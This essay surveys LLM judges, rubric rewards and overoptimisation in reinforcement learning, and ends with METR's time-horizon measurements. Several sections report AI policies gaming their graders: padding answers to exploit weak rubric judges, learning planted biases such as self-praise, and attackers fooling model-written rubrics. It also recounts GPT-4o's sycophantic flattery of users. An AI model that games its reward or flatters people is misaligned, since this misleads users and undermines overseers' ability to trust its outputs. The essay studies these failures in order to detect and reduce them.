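When a judge scores one draft at a time, the choice of scale affects its verdicts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models score the same material from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. Once rescaled, the models' scores matched closely across the three scales for tasks such as recognising toxic text, but much less closely for the quality of chatbot answers and summaries. Twelve graduate students also rated 150 of the items. The models' average agreed best with the students' average on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale.

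Comparing two drafts removes the need for a scale but still requires a sound judge. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists several known biases. Judges may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, because it is longer, or because they wrote it. A common remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and count only verdicts that stay the same.

Small models can do badly when they must judge a pair correctly in both orders. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two research papers had more citations. An untrained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was right in both orders on only 5.3% of pairs. Random guessing would have given 25%, so the order of the papers probably decided most of its answers. Swapping the order does not correct a judge's preference for longer text or for its own prose.

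Developers can turn comparisons between the policy's drafts into rewards. *ArenaRL* (2026) ranks the N drafts in a group, starting from 0 for the best, and gives each a reward of 1 − rank / (N − 1). With eight drafts, the best gets 1, the next 0.86 and the worst 0. Tong and colleagues instead compare every draft with every other and set each draft's reward to the share of its comparisons that it wins.

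With either method, the average reward is always 0.5, however good the drafts are. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which also uses tournaments within the group, warns that its reward curve therefore doesn't show whether training has converged. Ranking also gives different rewards to equally good drafts. If all eight drafts in a group are equally good, the resulting update is just noise, whereas a verifier would give eight equally successful attempts the same reward and produce no update.

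*Tournament Style RL*, a method presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses fixed opponents instead. Before training, the developers collect a small set of reference answers of varying quality and rank them. The reward for each new answer is the share of these references it beats. With ten references, an answer that beats six scores 0.6 at any stage of training, so the average reward can rise as the policy improves. One mistaken verdict changes the score by only 0.1. On four subjective tasks and with two models, the method clearly outperformed existing ones, and people who compared the outputs blind agreed.

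Fixed references stop being useful once every draft beats all ten, because the rewards are then equal and GRPO gets no training signal. The references also don't cancel out a consistent bias, because a judge that favours length will favour a long draft in all ten matchups.

### The rubric reward formula

A rubric replaces one broad question about quality with several narrow ones. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues study, each prompt has its own list of criteria. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the reply should do and negative for something it shouldn't. An LLM judge decides whether each criterion holds (g = 1) or not (g = 0), and the reward is:

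R = [Σ w·g over positive weights + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative weights] / Σ |w|

A reply therefore earns credit both for doing what it should and for avoiding what it shouldn't, and the total always lies between 0 and 1. Here is an invented draft of the message to the colleague:

*"Hi Sam, your team has put a huge amount into this launch. We've now missed two milestones and I no longer think June is realistic. I wanted you to hear that from me first."*

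| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says plainly that the project is failing | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Acknowledges the colleague's work | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Suggests a next step | +2 | No | 0 |
| Blames the colleague | −4 | No | 4 |

The reward is 12 / 14, or 0.86. A stricter judge might decide that "no longer realistic" doesn't plainly say the project is failing. The reward would then be 7 / 14, or 0.50, even though the two judges agree on everything else. A message that read only "Hi Sam" would still get 4 / 14, or 0.29, for not blaming anyone.

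Errors can enter when someone writes the criteria, sets the weights or applies the rubric. The four criteria don't mention whether the praise sounds sincere, and nobody can measure whether plain speaking deserves a weight of 5 and a next step a weight of 2. Unlike a reward model, a rubric makes such choices visible and easy to change, but they are still matters of opinion.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured errors in applying rubrics by comparing several cheaper judges with the majority verdict of three leading models on replies to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-5 matched the majority on 92.6% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on only 61.9%. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave credit that the majority refused on 37.1% of criteria, and refused credit that the majority gave on 1.0%. In training on checkable tasks, giving undeserved credit was also more damaging than refusing deserved credit. The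 three leading models can be wrong too, so these figures measure agreement with strong judges, not accuracy.

Small error rates add up across a rubric. If errors were independent, a judge that is right on 92.6% of criteria would mark all four criteria for the message correctly 74% of the time, and one that is right on 82.9% would do so 47% of the time.

### Gains from training on rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tested whether rubrics make better rewards than a judge's overall mark. They trained some models using a separate rubric for each medical or scientific question, and others using a Likert score, where the judge rates the whole answer on a fixed scale. Scale AI, the data company behind the work, reports that rubric training raised the score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations from 0.2489 to 0.3194, a relative gain of 28%. The later conference paper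 puts the largest relative gain at 31%. Rubrics also matched or beat rewards that relied on reference answers written by experts.

The 28% gain came from RaR-Implicit, a version in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, without the weighted formula. The result shows that a judge gives a more useful reward when it has a list of what to look for, but not that adding up separate verdicts is the best way to use the list. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so some of the gain may come from the policy learning to write answers that do well on checklists.

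Many of the 2026 successors that Shan and Shao survey change where the criteria come from. RRD breaks coarse criteria into finer ones and adjusts their weights for correlations between them. Without this adjustment, three criteria that all reward reassurance would count it three times. EvoLM revises its rubrics as the policy improves, favouring those that help a fixed judge separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the policy change together, the criteria can drift from what anyone intended.

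Other researchers rely more on experts. Mehta, Panavas and Chen (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, argue for expert-written rubrics for complex instructions and office tasks, although their employer, Surge AI, sells expert-made training data. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, ask experts to review only a small number of outputs. Ye and Benton train against a proxy reward until further training stops helping, collect fresh feedback on what the policy now writes, and update the proxy before continuing. These updates address a weakness of any fixed rubric, since a policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors and whatever the criteria leave out.

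### Meta's expert-aligned rubrics

All these methods assume that the judge can recognise good work. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this on research writing in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They removed one section from each of a set of high-quality published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. They then showed an LLM judge the two versions in both orders and asked which was better. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 were both writers and judges.

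The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When they used rubrics GPT-5.6 had generated for each paper, the AI version scored higher every time. These more explicit standards made the grading worse because they were mostly checklists of claims, methods and results, which rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper and penalised writers for deliberately leaving things out.

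The remedy used expert writing as the label. The researchers started with the instructions that tell a model how to write a rubric for a given paper. They gave another language model, the optimiser, the cases where the resulting rubrics scored the AI version above the original, and it revised the instructions. They used eight papers for this process and held out five. On the held-out papers, the human sections went from scoring 4.2 points below the AI versions to about 2.8 points above them. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the new rubrics with GRPO. For research papers, they repeated the cycle, writing new rubrics to target the faults that remained.

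The table shows scores on the learned rubrics, which GPT-5.6 judged with human writing set at 10. For research papers, each score is the model's lowest on three successive sets of rubrics.

| Task | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of research papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

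The researchers chose the rubrics behind these scores because human writing scored higher on them than AI writing, so a high human score is partly built in. The rubrics might detect good writing or merely signs of human authorship. One result suggests that they detect good writing. The human sections beat GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when the original paper was of high quality, by 0.95 when it was medium and by only 0.37 when it was low. If the rubrics detected only human authorship, there would be no obvious reason for the gap to vary with the paper's quality.

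The rubrics also missed plain changes in style. The human-written stories averaged 17.1 words per sentence. The model averaged 13.4 before training on the rubrics and 27.1 after. When the researchers added a small program that compared features such as sentence length and punctuation with the human text, the average fell to 19.7. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without the program. A program can therefore check some of what readers perceive as tone, including changes that the LLM judge missed here.

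Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) quotes Jason Weston, one of the Meta researchers: "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". "Slop" is a common name for low-quality AI writing. The human evidence for the claim is 38 blind judgements by the researchers themselves, who preferred the trained model by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories.

Margins that wide are very unlikely to be luck, and authors are well placed to judge a section of their own paper. In the opinion of the people who designed the method, training on the rubrics improved a mid-sized model's writing. However, the human judges compared the trained model only with the same model before training, so their results don't show that it writes as well as experts or the leading models. Li and colleagues call the human study small and preliminary, and say that the rubrics may still be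 biased towards their model.

The remedy also depends on a capable judge. Using the same learned rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B still scored AI writing above human writing on stories and Wikipedia articles, while stronger judges did not. The researchers suspect that a weak judge also explains the small gain on Wikipedia articles.

### Citations as a substitute for taste

Sometimes a later event can replace the judge's opinion. Tong and colleagues apply this to "scientific taste", the ability to recognise and propose research ideas with lasting influence. They check which of two papers gathered more citations instead of asking experts which is more promising, so a prediction of the winner can be checked against the citation counts.

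The training data consisted of 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million published up to 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. A model read the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose one. It was trained with GRPO and rewarded for choosing the more cited paper. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%. On papers from 2025, after the training period, the trained Qwen model reached 83.1%.

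The model learned more than which authors are famous or which topics are popular, because its accuracy still rose by 8 to 12 points on pairs matched for author and institution or for topic. The improvement also transferred to a different measure of quality, peer-review scores. The model's accuracy at predicting which of two papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had the higher review scores rose from 76.8% to 88.5%.

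The evidence is weaker for proposing ideas. The researchers trained another model to suggest follow-up research, using a smaller trained judge to reward each idea by its win rate against others in its group. A panel of three LLMs preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. When the reward came from a judge with no citation training, the panel's figure was 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the judge's citation training, which added 8.5 points. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the panel's opinion is a proxy for the lasting influence that the method was meant to predict.

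Citations are also a poor record of merit. *MIRAI* (2026), a study of predicting research impact, summarises long-standing complaints that citation counts are open to bias and manipulation, vary by field, and disadvantage recent papers and early-career researchers. Matching papers by field and date reduces some of these problems, but Tong and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't help with papers whose importance emerges only decades later. Citation counts don't distinguish papers that others build on from papers they cite as mistaken, and they leave out promising ideas that nobody pursued.

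Even a substitute this imperfect is hard to find for the message to the colleague. The project's recovery depends far more on budgets, staff and luck than on the wording of one message. Whether the colleague felt respected is closer to what matters, but there is usually no record of it that could be used for training.

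## What happens when a model is trained hard against a subjective grader

A grader that closely matches human judgements of a policy's current answers can become unreliable after a thousand updates, because training favours whatever the grader overrates. To detect this, researchers score the policy with both the grader that supplies the reward and a stronger grader not used in training.

### The proxy rises and quality falls

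Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold". They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. Then they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

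Both scores rose at first. Then the gold score began to fall while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation.

They compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the policy from its starting point, they used the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If d is that distance, the gain in gold score under best-of-n closely follows

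R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly the decline sets in. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β. If the formula holds far enough, the whole gain has gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with a logarithm in place of the second d.

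Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and a milder decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. The larger of two policies gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from the original policy. The usual penalty for drifting from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

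Ordinary noise in the proxy score would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width. An answer two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, one point above average in quality. Quality rises half as much as the proxy score, but it keeps rising with more optimisation. The gold score can fall only if the noise has a different distribution, or if the errors are concentrated in the kinds of answer that optimisation favours.

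Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how much data a proxy needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit, so once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. The rule fitted the experimental results very closely, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Under this rule, the limit rises slowly with extra data. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, which raises the limit on the gain by only about 25%. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so the rule may not apply exactly to reinforcement learning.

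### Scale AI's weak and strong judges

Rubrics might resist this problem, because a specific criterion seems harder to satisfy by accident than a general impression of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this at Scale AI by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they did two runs that differed only in the judge, which the paper calls a "verifier". One run took its rewards from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, and the other from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

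A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the reference score. The panel applied the same rubrics and reward formula to the same answers as the training grader, so any gap between the training score and the reference score came from the difference in judges.

The researchers tested the policy on 300 held-out prompts every 25 training steps. At each check, they identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by rubric weight, that all three panel members reject. If the new credits are worth 40 points and the panel unanimously rejects 26 points' worth, the rate is 65%. A credit that only two members reject doesn't count as exploitation, which makes the measure conservative.

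| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel's majority, before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can be above zero without any hacking. New credits include many borderline cases, where judges make most of their mistakes, and some verdicts change by chance from one check to the next. Once the policy stops improving, these chance changes make up a larger share of the new credits, which could raise the rate even if the policy has learned no new way to fool the judge.

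Scores on a separate test are therefore important evidence. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the score of the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Training with the weak judge still improved the policy overall, but the last 250 steps reversed about a fifth of the gain.

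The two judges were much closer in an ordinary accuracy test, which compared their verdicts with those of human experts on a fixed set of answers. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 out of 100 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1. The comparison is loose because those answers came from older GPT-4 models and the rubrics were different. Even so, it would have been hard to predict from a gap of four to six points how differently the judges would perform as sources of reward.

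A more capable policy did not prevent exploitation. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models reached higher reference scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that the whole panel refused. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each case, and these explanations fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here illustrate each group with the message about the failing project.

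- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole. It might credit "says the project is failing and proposes a new date" when the message gives no date.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something implied as if the answer had stated it. A friendly tone might earn credit for "acknowledges the colleague's work".
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic. A message that merely mentions June might earn credit for "explains why June is unrealistic".

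GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy therefore seems to have produced more and more answers that triggered the judges' existing weaknesses, without finding new ways to fool them. Language models both described and sorted the errors, so the percentages are approximate.

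### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Checking every criterion with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside grader.

The current policy writes ten answers to a prompt with the rubric in its context. The same policy then assigns each answer a log-probability, once with the rubric and once without it. The gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. It is normally negative, because the policy is less likely to write such an answer without the rubric. As the policy learns to write that way without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

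In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the reference score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, around when the reference score peaked, but nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop. Using the gap to decide when to stop had only a modest practical benefit. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81% of the best reference score, while stopping at the smallest gap lost at most 0.13%.

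The method also assumes that the rubric describes good answers. A policy that learns to satisfy a bad rubric will close the gap too.

### Satisfying the rubric with worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues next asked whether the medical policy trained with the strong judge wrote better answers than the original model. The three panel models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubrics, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them.

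The judges without rubrics also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points after training. Factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. These criteria carried about 90% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or avoiding a fault carried less than 9%. Rubric writers can easily list facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might be misleading or padded. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding material, even when the judge applies every criterion correctly. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success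 on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

HealthBench offers some support for this explanation. Its rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and avoiding faults, and the trained policy's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points on its prompts. But HealthBench differs in other ways, and the researchers did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline would disappear.

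How strongly the judges preferred the original model also depends on their instructions. The researchers told the judges who had no rubrics to rate conciseness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This would count against the trained policy's style. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, although no human experts compared the two sets of answers.

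A better judge more than halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and reduced it by about four fifths in science. But judges without rubrics still preferred the trained science policy in only 37.6% of comparisons.

All these policies are small by current standards. The researchers ran each setting only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. The panel may also miss the same problems as the judges it was checking.

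### Dropping criteria at random

If a policy learns to exploit a rubric because the criteria are the same at every training step, varying them might make exploitation harder. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Dropout* on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, they removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria before computing the reward. They graded all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO could still compare them.

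GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, gave the reference score on test sets separate from the training data. The table shows results for the largest model, as percentages.

| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reference score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
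| Average reference score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Criteria that only the training judge credits, steps 400–600 | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |

Dropout made little difference to the best score and mainly slowed the decline afterwards. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Late in training with the full rubric, answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

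Stopping training at the peak would work better than dropout if the developer could identify the peak, because the full-rubric policy's best score was higher than the dropout policy's average late in training. Dropout is more useful when the developer can't get the reference scores needed to find the peak, because it adds no calls to the judge.

Over many steps, dropout keeps the average rewards for the criteria in the same proportion, so the policy is still rewarded for satisfying all of them, but it changes the noise in the reward. An answer that beats the others on only one criterion loses its advantage whenever that criterion is dropped, while an answer that is better on many criteria usually keeps its lead. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout helps and say they have not established it as the mechanism.

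Duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random removal. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together gave better reference scores in both fields and at every model size. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers, also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

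Much of the undeserved credit remained in every version, which is unsurprising because dropout changes which verdicts count but doesn't correct the judge.

### Planting a bias in the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, and the true quality of an answer is usually unknown. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided both problems by adding a bias on purpose. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a specific format. They used the score without the bonus as the measure of quality.

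Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on medical tasks, with one planted bias per run. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It found a bias sooner when the feature that bias rewarded already tended to appear in good answers early in training. The researchers suggest that, in those cases, rewarding good answers also reinforced the feature.

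The biases that took longest to appear did the most damage. Self-praise appeared last on both kinds of task. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On an instruction-following test, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. A short trial run could therefore miss a judge's most harmful bias.

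Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads training logs and looks for where hacking begins, without seeing the bonus. The best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. The agent only detects hacking, so someone still has to fix the reward. It also hasn't been tested on the mixture of biases found in an ordinary judge, since each run had only one.

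### Testing a rubric before training

A model-written rubric can be faulty before training starts. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer, so an honest answer had to admit that the evidence was insufficient. A strong model then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well on it. The rubric failed if this answer made unsupported claims and still scored at least as high as an honest one.

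One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The evidence included no trials of prevention. One model's rubric equated the lack of trials with a probability of zero and awarded marks for "0.0%". The attacker gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

On 150 tasks, the attacker beat between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote them. On 45 tasks that the researchers selected for difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. Three of the models wrote rubrics for the hard tasks again, this time with an instruction that the rubric must reward faithful use of evidence. The attacker still beat 22%, 36% and 49% of their rubrics.

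Rubrics based on a prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims did not lose on any of the 45 hard tasks. This was expected, because the final check for unsupported claims used the same lists, but it shows that much safer rubrics are possible for these tasks.

The failure rates also depend heavily on which model makes the final check. With the rubrics, attacks and scores held fixed, the failure rate for one model's rubrics was 33% when Claude Opus 5 made the check and 76% when GPT-5.6-sol did. Qin and colleagues do not determine which was more accurate.

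These percentages are not comparable with the results for dropout. Qin and colleagues measured what a deliberate attacker could do when shown the rubric, and did not train a policy. A policy in training never sees the rubric and has to find its weaknesses by trial and error, though it gets many thousands of attempts.

### OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o

In April 2025, a similar fault appeared in a released product, GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. After an update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April, the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

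OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said that it trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift stronger.

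Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

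The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the company had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would likely do well on it. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they came from a different source than the ratings.

Each change to the model had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each one had contributed to the sycophancy and described its explanation as an early assessment. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said that problems with personality, deception or reliability could now block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or an expert's judgement.

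### A reward for playfulness and a habit of mentioning goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a reward for tone led the company's models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025.

ChatGPT at the time offered a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic, and OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for that style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions per response were about 78 times as common with the personality as without it.

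The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only to samples with them. OpenAI had also reused some of the models' own answers as training examples, which could reinforce the habit.

OpenAI could trace the cause because a word is easy to search for and count. Even so, several months passed between the first investigation and the discovery of the faulty reward. A slight tendency to reassure too much would be much harder to find this way, since no single word identifies it.

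OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

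## Whether AI has improved faster on checkable tasks

Verifier's law implies that AI should have improved faster at fixing bugs than at breaking bad news. To test this, researchers would have to measure both skills at several dates, on comparable scales. They have many such measurements for software. For judgement they mostly have single measurements of recent models, which show a gap in ability but not whether it is growing.

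### METR's time horizons

METR tracks progress through a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance that a model with time horizon h completes a task of length t is

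P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take people 6.75 hours.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

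The pace has also increased. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter still, at about 110 days. The faster pace coincides with the spread of training on verifiable rewards, as verifier's law would predict. But Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that much larger training runs had not produced very large jumps.

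METR's trend seems fairly solid, although the horizons themselves are less certain. The original method treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with realistic uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time.

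*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that human times for the newest tasks are mostly estimates. Cost is one obstacle to measuring them, since two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time.

A steady doubling time also doesn't mean steady progress in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same proportional increase can represent different amounts of progress even within software, it is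 harder still to compare a doubling time in software with progress on another kind of task.

### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

METR's November update also covered tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. According to the same summary, METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

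These two statements are compatible if METR's bar is lower than the standard for actual use. Faisal describes the staff's verdict in terms of actual use, as a finding that no design was good enough for METR's own research. The better rating is evidence of real improvement within a year, but it doesn't show how fast the improvement was. Nobody has said how far apart the two ratings are, or how many more such steps it would take to reach a useful evaluation.

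In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a test that METR (2026) had already used in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) explains that each LMCA item pairs a short text defending a position, for example in ethics or decision theory, with a critique of it. Experts give the critique an overall rating and also rate how central the point it attacks is, how strong, correct and clear the critique is, and how much of it is irrelevant. The idea is that people who disagree about the position may still agree on whether a critique of it is good.

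A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings in the dataset. Since every argument has at least one rating, more than half have exactly one. A model that disagrees with the rating on one of those arguments may disagree with that one expert but not with experts in general.

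The way Redwood Research built LMCA may also exaggerate the models' weakness. Redwood filtered the model-written critiques with LLM judges, so the remaining critiques are somewhat more likely to be ones that such judges overrate. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* notes this effect but calls it fairly weak. It also found that further training on LMCA made a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model better at rating critiques, though the model could have improved simply by relying less on superficial signs of quality.

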